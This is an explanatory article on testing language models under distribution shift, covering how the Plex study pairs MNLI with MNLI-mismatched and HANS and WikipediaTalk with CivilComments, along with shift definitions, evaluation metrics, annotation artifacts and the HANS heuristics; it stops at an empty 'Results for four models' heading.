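# Testing language models under distribution shift: MNLI-mismatched, HANS, WikipediaTalk and CivilComments

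## Distribution shift and how the four datasets are paired

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. A classifier that sorts Wikipedia comments well may sort comments on a newspaper's site badly. Researchers look for such failures with test sets that differ from the training set in a known way.

Distribution shift is well studied in two language tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In toxicity detection, a model decides whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. Studies in this area repeatedly use MNLI-mismatched and HANS for inference, and WikipediaTalk and CivilComments for toxicity. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used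 all four datasets to test how reliable large pretrained models are, and this section describes how that paper paired training sets with test sets.

### What a held-out test set measures

Developers usually test a model on examples that come from the same source as the training examples but were kept out of training. If p(x, y) is the probability that the source produces input x with correct label y, then accuracy on these held-out examples estimates the probability that the model will correctly label a new example drawn from p. A larger held-out set makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate alone puts no limit on how badly the model might do on inputs that p hardly ever produces.

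This matters partly because models can score well for bad reasons. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give the example of a premise, "The judge was paid by the actor", that entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model may answer correctly by working out who paid whom, or by following a much cruder rule that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, so that the judge pays the actor, the crude rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong. A shallow rule like this, which is right on most training examples but wrong on others, is called a heuristic.

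Suppose that one pair in a hundred from the training source breaks the rule. About one pair in a hundred in the held-out set will break it too, so a model that relies on the rule loses roughly one point of accuracy there. On a test where every pair breaks the rule, the same model gets every answer wrong. Training does little to correct this reliance, because a rule that is nearly always right leaves little error to reduce. The held-out set resembles the training data, but the data that models receive in use rarely do, as Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) point out in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*.

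With pretrained models it is less obvious what counts as the training data. The T5 language models in the Plex study had already trained on hundreds of gigabytes of English web text, which may well have included text in the style of news comments, before the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further on labelled examples of one task). Here, a test example is therefore "in-distribution" if it comes from the same source as the labelled fine-tuning set, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if it does not. This convention is workable, though *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that OOD is still harder to define for language than for other kinds of data, partly because nobody has a natural model of how language as a whole is distributed. Broad pretraining does seem to help up to a point. According to a survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution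 Data* (2025), large language models withstand mild changes of input but can fail abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

### Covariate shift and subpopulation shift

In a covariate shift the inputs change, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution:

p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y | x) = q(y | x).

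Tran and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and must label a drawing of a dog. The drawing looks unlike the training pictures, but "dog" is still the right answer. Since p(y | x) describes the task, this kind of test shows whether the model learned the task or only how to do it on familiar inputs.

Because p(y | x) is fixed, one remedy is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), as *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes. An input twice as common in the test data as in the training data then counts double. Weighting can't make up for missing drawings if the training data contain none, because there are no examples of them to weight.

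Subpopulation shift starts from the idea that the training data are a mixture of groups. Let P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₖ be the distributions of the separate groups, and let the α's be their shares of the training data, which add up to 1. The test data contain the same groups in different shares, the β's:

p = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₖPₖ

q = β₁P₁ + β₂P₂ + … + βₖPₖ

An example here is a model trained on dogs of every breed and tested only on terriers. The terriers look the same as in training, but they now make up all of the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of shifts taken from real applications, adds the condition that every group in the test must also occur in training. It contrasts this with domain generalisation, where the test groups are entirely new, such as a hospital that supplied no training images.

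A subpopulation shift is also a covariate shift if the input alone reveals which group an example belongs to, because changing the groups' shares then changes p(x) but not p(y | x). In practice, the two kinds of shift differ in which score people want to know, which is usually the average for new inputs and the score on the worst-scoring group for subpopulations.

The correct answer doesn't change in either example. When it does change for the same input, researchers call this concept shift. For example, a word that once expressed dislike may become slang for something good, and a sentiment classifier that learned the old usage will then misread it. With real text, it is often hard to know whether the labels have changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a statistical test for this question and applies it to a toxicity classifier on CivilComments. The test looks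 for a subgroup of at least 5 per cent of the comments in which changed inputs or changed labels reduce accuracy by more than 5 per cent. It found evidence of such a fall from changed inputs (a p-value of 0.00) and none from changed labels (0.83), though the second result does not show that the labels stayed the same. The comments in the affected subgroup dealt more often with politics, society, race and identity.

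Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) raise a further difficulty in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Part of a shift may lie in unobserved variables, and established adjustment methods deal only with the observable part. The paper finds that this can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training.

### The two tasks

The NLI training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define its three labels by what follows if the premise is true. Under entailment the hypothesis must be true as well, under contradiction it must be false, and a neutral hypothesis is one for which neither holds. These pairs come from their corpus:

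| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment |
| I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral |
| Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction |

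The labels record the majority judgement of the annotators. At least one annotator read the vegetarian pair as entailment, and at least one thought the girlfriend pair was neutral. So even on familiar text, a perfect score would mean agreement with most annotators, not all of them.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. To score a three-label model on it, McCoy and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Tran and colleagues likewise treat NLI as a two-way choice. Random guessing is right half the time on HANS, which is balanced between its two labels, but only a third of the time with three equally common labels, so the same accuracy means less on HANS than on three-label MNLI.

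Koh and colleagues print some comments from CivilComments, including one that raters judged non-toxic: "I applaud your father. He was a good man! We need more like him." A mild toxic example begins "Maybe you should learn to write a coherent sentence" and goes on to complain, with an abbreviated swear word, that nobody can follow the point. Another non-toxic comment, "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses," mentions an identity group, meaning a demographic group such as a religion, a gender or a race. The identity label records the group a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's own, although this writer does identify as Christian.

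### Which set trains and which set tests

Tran and colleagues arrange the datasets as follows:

| Training set | Test for covariate shift | Test for subpopulation shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI-mismatched | HANS |
| WikipediaTalk | CivilComments | CivilComments-Identity |

MNLI-mismatched consists of sentence pairs from five genres that are absent from the MNLI training data. HANS consists of sentence pairs built from templates so that heuristics based on shared words and phrases fail. WikipediaTalk contains roughly 200,000 comments that editors left on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. CivilComments is a much larger collection of comments from news sites, and CivilComments-Identity is the subset that explicitly mentions identity groups.

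Researchers always train the classifier on WikipediaTalk and then test it on CivilComments, whose comments come from news sites. The score on held-out WikipediaTalk comments is the in-distribution baseline, just as the score on genres covered by MNLI's training data is the baseline for MNLI-mismatched.

The two covariate shifts differ in size. In the shift to MNLI-mismatched, which Tran and colleagues call low-degree, a model trained on government reports, fiction and telephone calls is tested on fundraising letters and in-person conversations. They call the shift to CivilComments high-degree because the training comments come from web discussions before 2015 and the test comments from news sites between 2015 and 2017. Calling this second shift a covariate shift assumes that raters would have given the same comment the same label in both collections.

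The column headings deserve some caution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, classifies HANS as covariate shift because its sentences are unusual inputs to an unchanged task. Tran and colleagues treat it as subpopulation shift because such sentences represent a rare part of what MNLI covers. Both readings are defensible because the definitions overlap. The Plex paper is also inconsistent, since an appendix labels MNLI-mismatched as the subpopulation shift.

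A classifier trained on WikipediaTalk has never trained on news comments, so testing it on CivilComments-Identity changes both the site and the share of comments that mention an identity group. Its score there is best compared with its score on CivilComments as a whole, which holds the site fixed. Koh and colleagues avoid the problem by training on CivilComments and testing on comments about other articles from the same platform. Their setup is much closer to a pure subpopulation shift, so their results do not measure the effect of moving from Wikipedia to news comments.

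### Accuracy, AUROC and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model labels correctly. It can overstate how well a model performs when one label is rare. About 10 per cent of WikipediaTalk comments are toxic, so a model that labels every comment "non-toxic" is about 90 per cent accurate but finds no toxic comments.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by measuring how well a model ranks examples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5, as does the program that labels every comment "non-toxic".

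Suppose a model gives two toxic comments scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three non-toxic ones scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic comment scores higher in five of the six possible toxic/non-toxic pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5 for classifying a comment as toxic, the model gets four of the five comments right. If the model gives each comment half its former score on a new site, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but every score is now below 0.5, so accuracy falls to three in five. A good AUROC after a shift therefore does not guarantee that the old threshold still works.

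Both measures pool all the examples, and a pooled figure can conceal a failure on a small group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group in a list fixed in advance. Imagine a classifier and 10,000 comments:

| Group | Comments | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No identity group mentioned | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Non-toxic, identity group mentioned | 900 | 720 | 80% |
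| Toxic, identity group mentioned | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All comments | 10,000 | 9,320 | 93.2% |

The average accuracy is 93.2 per cent and the worst-group accuracy is 50 per cent. If the classifier got all 100 toxic comments in the last group wrong, the average would still be 92.7 per cent, a drop few people would notice. A subpopulation shift exposes this weakness. If the test contains only the 1,000 comments that mention an identity group, the shares of the three groups change from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the same classifier's accuracy falls to 77 per cent.

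The numbers are invented but plausible. Koh and colleagues trained a model on CivilComments in the ordinary way and measured an accuracy of 92.2 per cent on average and 56.0 per cent on the worst group. Worst-group figures are less stable than averages because they rest on fewer examples. In the imagined test, the worst-group figure of 50 per cent comes from 100 comments and has a standard error of 5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for the average.

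A lower score on a second test set does not by itself prove that the distribution shift caused the drop, since the second set may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on photographs from that region would struggle. The cleanest check is to train one model on the original source and another on data from the test source, then compare them on the same test examples. This requires many labelled examples from the test source, which are often unavailable, so researchers frequently compare one model's scores across test sets instead.

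The check can rule out distribution shift even when it seems the obvious explanation. In records of police stops in New York, Koh and colleagues found that models predicted weapon possession worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90 per cent of the stops. Training models on the worst-served groups did not narrow the gap. They concluded that the gap came from noisier data for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, rather than from distribution shift.

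## MNLI-mismatched: inference on genres absent from training

MNLI-mismatched is the milder of the two covariate shifts in the Plex study. From the first baselines in 2017 to BERT, models scored almost the same on its five new genres as on the genres they trained on. Those models may have learned inference in a way that carries over to new kinds of text. The two test sets may also differ little, and how the corpus was built gives some reason to think so.

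### Construction of the corpus

Williams and colleagues built MNLI because the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on its predecessor, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015. SNLI takes all its premises from image captions, so its sentences mostly describe visible scenes and seldom involve belief, obligation or the order of events. MNLI has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres. Nine come from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American speech and writing, and the tenth is freely available fiction.

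| Genre | Source of the premises | In training data? | Rater agreement | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fiction | Mystery, humour, western, science fiction and fantasy, 1912–2010 | Yes | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from public websites | Yes | 87.4% | 74.8% |
| Slate | Popular-culture articles from *Slate* magazine, 1996–2000 | Yes | 87.1% | 67.9% |
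| Telephone | Transcripts of telephone conversations, 1990–91 | Yes | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides, early 2000s | Yes | 89.9% | 73.7% |
| 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the attacks, 2004 | No | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face | Transcripts of in-person conversations, early 2000s | No | 89.5% | 71.2% |
| Letters | Charity fundraising letters, late 1990s to early 2000s | No | 90.1% | 74.7% |
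| OUP | Five Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | No | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for general readers, 1990–96 | No | 87.3% | 71.9% |

Rater agreement is the share of individual labels that match the final one. ESIM is the strongest of the neural networks that Williams and colleagues tried. Each training genre has between 77,000 and 83,000 training pairs. Every genre, in training or not, has 2,000 development and 2,000 test pairs, so the matched set (the five training genres) and the mismatched set are the same size. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

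For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". This gave one pair for each label. In a premise from the telephone genre, for example, the speaker recalls that someone else noticed something and that it was "really funny". The worker's contradiction was "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." In a premise from Verbatim, one of the mismatched genres, the writer warns readers that "if you need this book, it is probably too late", unless they are about to take a university entrance test. The contradiction was "It's never too late, unless you're about to take a test."

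Four more workers then labelled each development and test pair. With the author's own label, each pair had five, and the final label is the one with at least three votes. All five agreed on 58.2 per cent of pairs. For 1.8 per cent, no label had three votes, and standard scoring leaves those pairs out. To encourage care, the researchers labelled one per cent of the pairs themselves and paid workers a dollar for each answer that matched theirs. The training pairs were not checked this way. The majority overruled the author on 5.6 per cent of the checked pairs, so the training labels probably contain errors at about that rate.

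### Matched and mismatched scores

Williams and colleagues trained three neural networks as baselines. The simplest, CBOW, adds up vectors for the words in a sentence and ignores their order. A BiLSTM processes the words in sequence in both directions, and ESIM also compares the two sentences word by word. Later the same year, *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) reported on a competition in which five teams submitted systems for MNLI. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tested BERT-base, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, and averaged the results over six training runs.

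| Model | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the most frequent label | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| CBOW | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| BiLSTM | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Best single system in the competition | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Best combination of systems in the competition | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 84.9% |

The largest drop in the table is one point, and it is the only drop among the seven competition entries. Four of the seven did slightly better on the mismatched genres. Each competition score is based on about 7,500 pairs, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, and even the one-point drop could be chance. Nangia and colleagues had not expected this result, and concluded that all the systems had learned representations of meaning that were reasonably independent of genre.

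Williams and colleagues predicted that the gap would become more noticeable once models fitted the training genres better. BERT-base fits them much better than ESIM did but still shows no gap.

These comparisons use averages over different genres, some of which are harder than others. ESIM did worst on Slate, a training genre, and one of its best genres was fundraising letters, which were absent from training. Without Slate, its matched average would be 73.4 per cent, about a point above its mismatched average. Raters also agreed slightly more often on the mismatched genres. The difficulty of Slate and the somewhat cleaner labels in the mismatched genres could therefore mask a small drop in accuracy caused by moving to new genres. The best check would be to train a second model on the new genres, but the corpus has no training pairs from them.

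Genre matters when the training data are narrow. Williams and colleagues also trained separate CBOW models on single genres, and on each of those genres the model trained on it did best. Some skills still carried over to other genres. The telephone model was right on 63 per cent of face-to-face pairs, nearly a percentage point better than on telephone conversations. The Slate model did best of the single-genre models on both the 9/11 report and Verbatim, possibly because Slate articles cover many topics. A model trained on all five genres has therefore already learned from text similar to some of the five mismatched genres.

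### Familiar prompts and familiar workers

The mismatched set takes its premises from new sources but keeps most of the procedure the same. Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions for workers. One version covered three training genres (Slate, government reports and travel guides) and two mismatched genres (OUP and Verbatim), and another covered both telephone and face-to-face conversations. Only letters and the 9/11 report had instructions that no training genre used. All 387 workers belonged to one organised group. A typical mismatched pair therefore has an unfamiliar kind of premise but a hypothesis similar to those in training.

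SNLI gives some idea of what happens when both change. Its premises are captions, and its hypotheses came from workers on a different platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, who followed different instructions. An ESIM model trained on SNLI got 86.7 per cent of SNLI's test pairs right, while one trained on MNLI got only 60.7 per cent. Because the test pairs were identical, this 26-point fall is a real effect of distribution shift. Part of it surely comes from the captions, and part may come from habits of SNLI's writers that help only a model trained on their sentences. The two cannot be separated with this comparison, but it shows that training on MNLI does not generally protect a model against a change of source.

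Individual workers might have their own habits, and Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for them in the matched part of MNLI. BERT-base scored 82.9 per cent on the development set, and 84.5 per cent when it was also given a code for the worker who wrote each hypothesis, so knowing the worker helps to predict the label. But the model was poor at recognising workers from the text alone. Its F1 score, which combines how many of a worker's pairs it found with how often it was right when it named that worker, stayed below 0.5 out of 1 even for the five most productive workers.

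Geva and colleagues then held back all the pairs written by a group of five workers and tested the model on them. Across five such groups, accuracy ranged from 4.6 points below to 2.5 points above the accuracy on a random split of the same size. A low score could mean that the workers' style was unfamiliar or that their examples were difficult. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers held back the pairs of one prolific worker at a time, then moved up to 30 per cent of those pairs into the training data. On two question-answering datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, which clearly suggested that unfamiliar style had lowered the scores. On MNLI accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers attributed the differences there mostly to difficulty.

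This makes it unlikely that workers' personal quirks explain much of the small genre gap. Geva and colleagues sensibly recommend building test sets with workers who wrote none of the training data, but for MNLI this would probably change the scores by only a few points. Habits that most workers share are a more serious problem, because changing workers would leave those habits in place.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

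In a proper test of inference, nobody should be able to label a pair without reading the premise. Two groups checked this by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and short word sequences. It correctly labelled 53.9 per cent of matched pairs and 52.3 per cent of mismatched pairs. Always giving the most frequent label would get about 35 per cent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 55.5 and 55.2 per cent on the matched and mismatched development sets.

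The clues come from how workers write the hypotheses. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to negate it, so "no", "never" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. Both contradictions quoted above contain a negative word, one in a training genre and the other in a new one. To write something that might be true, workers often add a reason or a detail that the premise lacks, so "because" and "popular" are signs of a neutral pair. Entailments tend to be vaguer than their premises, with words like "some" and "various". None of these words is common, and the top five for contradiction each occur in fewer than 8 per cent of contradictory hypotheses. A classifier that reaches 54 per cent must therefore combine many weak clues, and deleting a short list of words would not solve the problem.

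These clues carry over well to new genres. A classifier that learned them from the five training genres lost 0.3 points on new genres in one study and 1.6 in the other. Workers negate a fundraising letter in much the same way as a travel guide. A full model that relies partly on the same clues will keep that part of its accuracy in a new genre, whether or not its understanding of the premises also carries over.

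Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets, which they grouped by how each was made. Proportionally, the classifier's gains over always giving the most frequent label were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request. It doubled that baseline on SNLI, a gain of 35 points, and beat it by more than half on MNLI, a gain of 20 points. On four of the other datasets it gained nothing. But it gained 21 points over a higher baseline on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another language task, so clues can also enter a dataset in other ways. Poliak and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on MNLI than on SNLI because a mixture of genres weakens the clues without removing them.

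Newer work finds the same thing in other data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model of SNLI is most confident about contradictions, with "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its main clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also beat the most frequent label on three datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the other two than on SNLI, which may mean that text from different language models shares patterns that differ from those in human workers' text.

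### The hard part of the mismatched set

To find out whether models use such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They put the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone into an "easy" part and the rest into a "hard" part. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on MNLI: ESIM, the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). Sanh and colleagues later scored BERT-base and TinyBERT, a miniature version with 4 million parameters, on the same hard parts.

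| Model | All matched | All mismatched | Hard part of mismatched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 68.2% | 48.5% |
| DAM | 72.0% | 72.1% | 56.2% |
| ESIM | 74.1% | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 76.5% | 64.4% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 84.9% | 76.7% |

Accuracy falls by a point at most when these models move to new genres. Within the new genres, it falls by 8 points for BERT-base and almost 20 for TinyBERT between the full set and the hard pairs. This second drop is smaller for stronger models, so they either rely less on the clues or do better without them. The two BERT models' full scores come from the development set and their hard scores from the test set, but this seems to make little difference. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, used only the mismatched development set and picked out the hard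 pairs with their own hypothesis-only classifier. BERT-base fell from 84.3 per cent on the full set to 75.6 per cent on the hard pairs, which implies that it got about 91 per cent of the easy pairs right. Clark and colleagues call the whole mismatched set their "in-domain" test, although it was designed to test models on new domains.

The whole drop can't be attributed to reliance on clues, because pairs that are easy to label from the hypothesis may also be easy for legitimate reasons, and filtering removes those pairs too. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the hard part also contains clues. Once the filter has removed the contradictions that contain "no", the word appears mostly in neutral pairs and entailments. Giving "no" any weight as a sign of contradiction then pushes a model toward wrong labels, whereas on a balanced set the word would only be uninformative.

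Clark and colleagues trained a version of BERT-base so that hypothesis-only clues were of little use during training, and treated its score as an approximate upper limit on what removing the clues could achieve. It reached 79.8 per cent on the hard pairs, 4 points above ordinary BERT-base. So perhaps half of the 9-point drop comes from reliance on the clues, and the other half from pairs that are difficult anyway. The share due to the clues may be even smaller, because the adjusted model scored only 76.9 per cent on the whole mismatched set, or about 75 per cent on the easy pairs. A model that does worse on easy pairs than on hard ones has probably learned to predict against the clues, which raises its score on the hard pairs.

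Sanh and colleagues looked for the clues in a model's mistakes. They sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT had labelled wrongly with high confidence. In 43 per cent, it had answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negative word. In one such pair, the premise says that Jon "stood in silence", which entails the hypothesis, "Jon didn't say anything." In another 43 per cent, TinyBERT had answered "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis had at least five words in common. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this overlap because it never receives the premise, so models can still use the overlap as a clue on the hard part of MNLI.

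### Disagreement among raters

Some of the remaining predictions counted as errors may be correct. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 pairs in the matched development set, choosing pairs where only three of the original five people had agreed. They screened the new raters with test questions and kept checking them throughout. The majority label changed for 32 per cent of the pairs. In one of these, someone sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The official label is neutral, but 94 of the 100 new raters chose entailment.

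The changed labels make up about 5 per cent of the matched development set, so a model that always gave the larger panel's answer would lose about five points against the official labels. The study did not relabel the mismatched set, but raters agreed about as often on that set, so a similar limit probably applies. Wrong labels may also be more common in the hard part, because its filter selects pairs whose label differs from the one the hypothesis suggests, and a wrong label will often differ in this way.

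Disagreement among people doesn't explain all of the models' errors. RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT and one of the best models in the study, matched 67 per cent of the official labels on these disputed pairs and 64 per cent of the new ones. Nie and colleagues had a second panel of 100 people label a sample of the pairs, and that panel's majority matched 66 per cent of the official labels but 86 per cent of the new ones. The model therefore did about as well as the panel on the official labels but far worse on the new ones, which are a better estimate of what most readers think. On SNLI and MNLI pairs together, the models' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent where people agreed most to about 50 per cent where they agreed least. A difference of a point or two between strong models on MNLI, matched or mismatched, may therefore be weak evidence of which one is better at inference.

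### What passing the test rules out

The test can still identify a bad model. When Williams and colleagues trained a CBOW model on captions alone, it did worse on every MNLI genre than comparable models trained on any single MNLI genre. A model trained on government reports that failed on fundraising letters would be unfit for almost any practical use. Passing is therefore necessary for trusting a model with new genres, and the models in the tables above pass for edited prose and transcribed conversation in American English.

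MNLI-mismatched is a weak test of distribution shift because only the premise comes from a new genre. A developer might use an inference model to check whether each sentence of a machine-written summary follows from the original document. The document may resemble one of MNLI's genres, but no crowd worker wrote the hypotheses, and none was written to be definitely incorrect. The clues that the model learned from MNLI's hypotheses may be absent or may point to the wrong label, and a score on MNLI-mismatched does not estimate how much accuracy the model would lose as a result.

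The mismatched set also contains few pairs that would expose a reliance on shared words. Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs by linguistic feature and marked only 6 or 7 per cent for word overlap. The BiLSTM baseline labelled 50 per cent of these pairs correctly in the matched genres and 58 per cent in the mismatched genres, compared with about 67 per cent on the full test sets. A sample of some 65 pairs is too small to show whether overlap caused the lower accuracy.

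## HANS: sentence pairs on which word overlap misleads

Every pair in HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, has a hypothesis made only of words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues built the set to find out how much models trained on MNLI rely on shared words. BERT-base classified 84 per cent of MNLI's test pairs correctly but only about 12 per cent of the HANS pairs without entailment.

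### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models rely on three heuristics, each a rule for answering "entailment". The lexical overlap heuristic gives this answer whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order. The subsequence heuristic gives it when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic requires the run to be a complete phrase or clause in the premise's parse tree, the diagram that linguists use to show how the words of a sentence group together. Each heuristic succeeds on some pairs and fails on others:

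| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. | The banker saw the actor. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
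| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic, because a complete clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore answers "entailment" to all six pairs. "The lawyer danced" would not mislead a model that follows only the constituent heuristic, because these words are adjacent in the premise but do not form a clause there. "The lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer", and the senator is the one who danced.

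### Why models might learn them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs to which each heuristic applies. The heuristics are nested, so each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 89 per cent of the pairs it covers, and the other two heuristics on about 95 per cent of theirs. The 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn a second crude rule for these, answering "contradiction" when a negation disappears, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. That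 leaves 128 pairs from which the model could learn that word order matters. In one of them, the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that the imbalance may come from crowd workers reusing the premise's words to save effort when they wrote entailed hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues expect the same imbalance in any inference dataset written by crowd workers, whatever the genre.

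Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6 per cent of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, so a rule that applied to them alone would add little to a model's accuracy. Models more plausibly learn a graded rule, in which each additional shared word makes "entailment" more likely. The HANS pairs would then be extreme cases of a pattern that appears in much more of the training data.

### From template to sentence pair

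McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five that produce entailed hypotheses and five that produce hypotheses the premise does not entail. One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is:

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

N₁ and N₂ stand for nouns, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots with "managers", "near", "scientist" and "resigned" gives the premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis "The scientist resigned." In the premise, the managers resigned, and the scientist may or may not have. The correct label is the same whatever words fill the slots, so nobody has to label each pair. A program produced 1,000 pairs from each template, for 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all.

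The researchers kept the three groups separate. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a complete constituent of its premise. A model that follows only a narrow heuristic should therefore fail in one group but not the others.

HANS also uses a core vocabulary in which every noun can plausibly be the subject of every verb, or the object of every verb that takes one. Otherwise, a template could turn "The student read the book" into "The book read the student", and a model could reject the hypothesis because books don't read.

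McCoy and colleagues also controlled for verbs with several uses. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where "believe" takes a person as its object could hardly be expected to get this right. For such templates, they chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant use.

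### Two labels and a misleading average

HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" because the difference is often unclear for its pairs. For example, if the premise is "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is neutral in strict logic, since each may have helped the other. But the premise also suggests that the help went only one way, so MNLI's annotators, who were not applying strict logic, might have chosen "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues got similar results when they merged the labels before training instead of converting the models' answers afterwards.

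Overall accuracy on HANS is hard to interpret, because very different strategies give the same figure:

| Strategy | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answer "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Choose one of MNLI's three labels at random | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Choose one of the two HANS labels at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) points out that a model choosing at random among three labels will answer "non-entailment" two-thirds of the time, because two of the labels count as that answer. A score of 50 per cent could therefore come from a model that always follows the heuristics or from one that guesses. Only separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves can distinguish the two.

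### Results for four models

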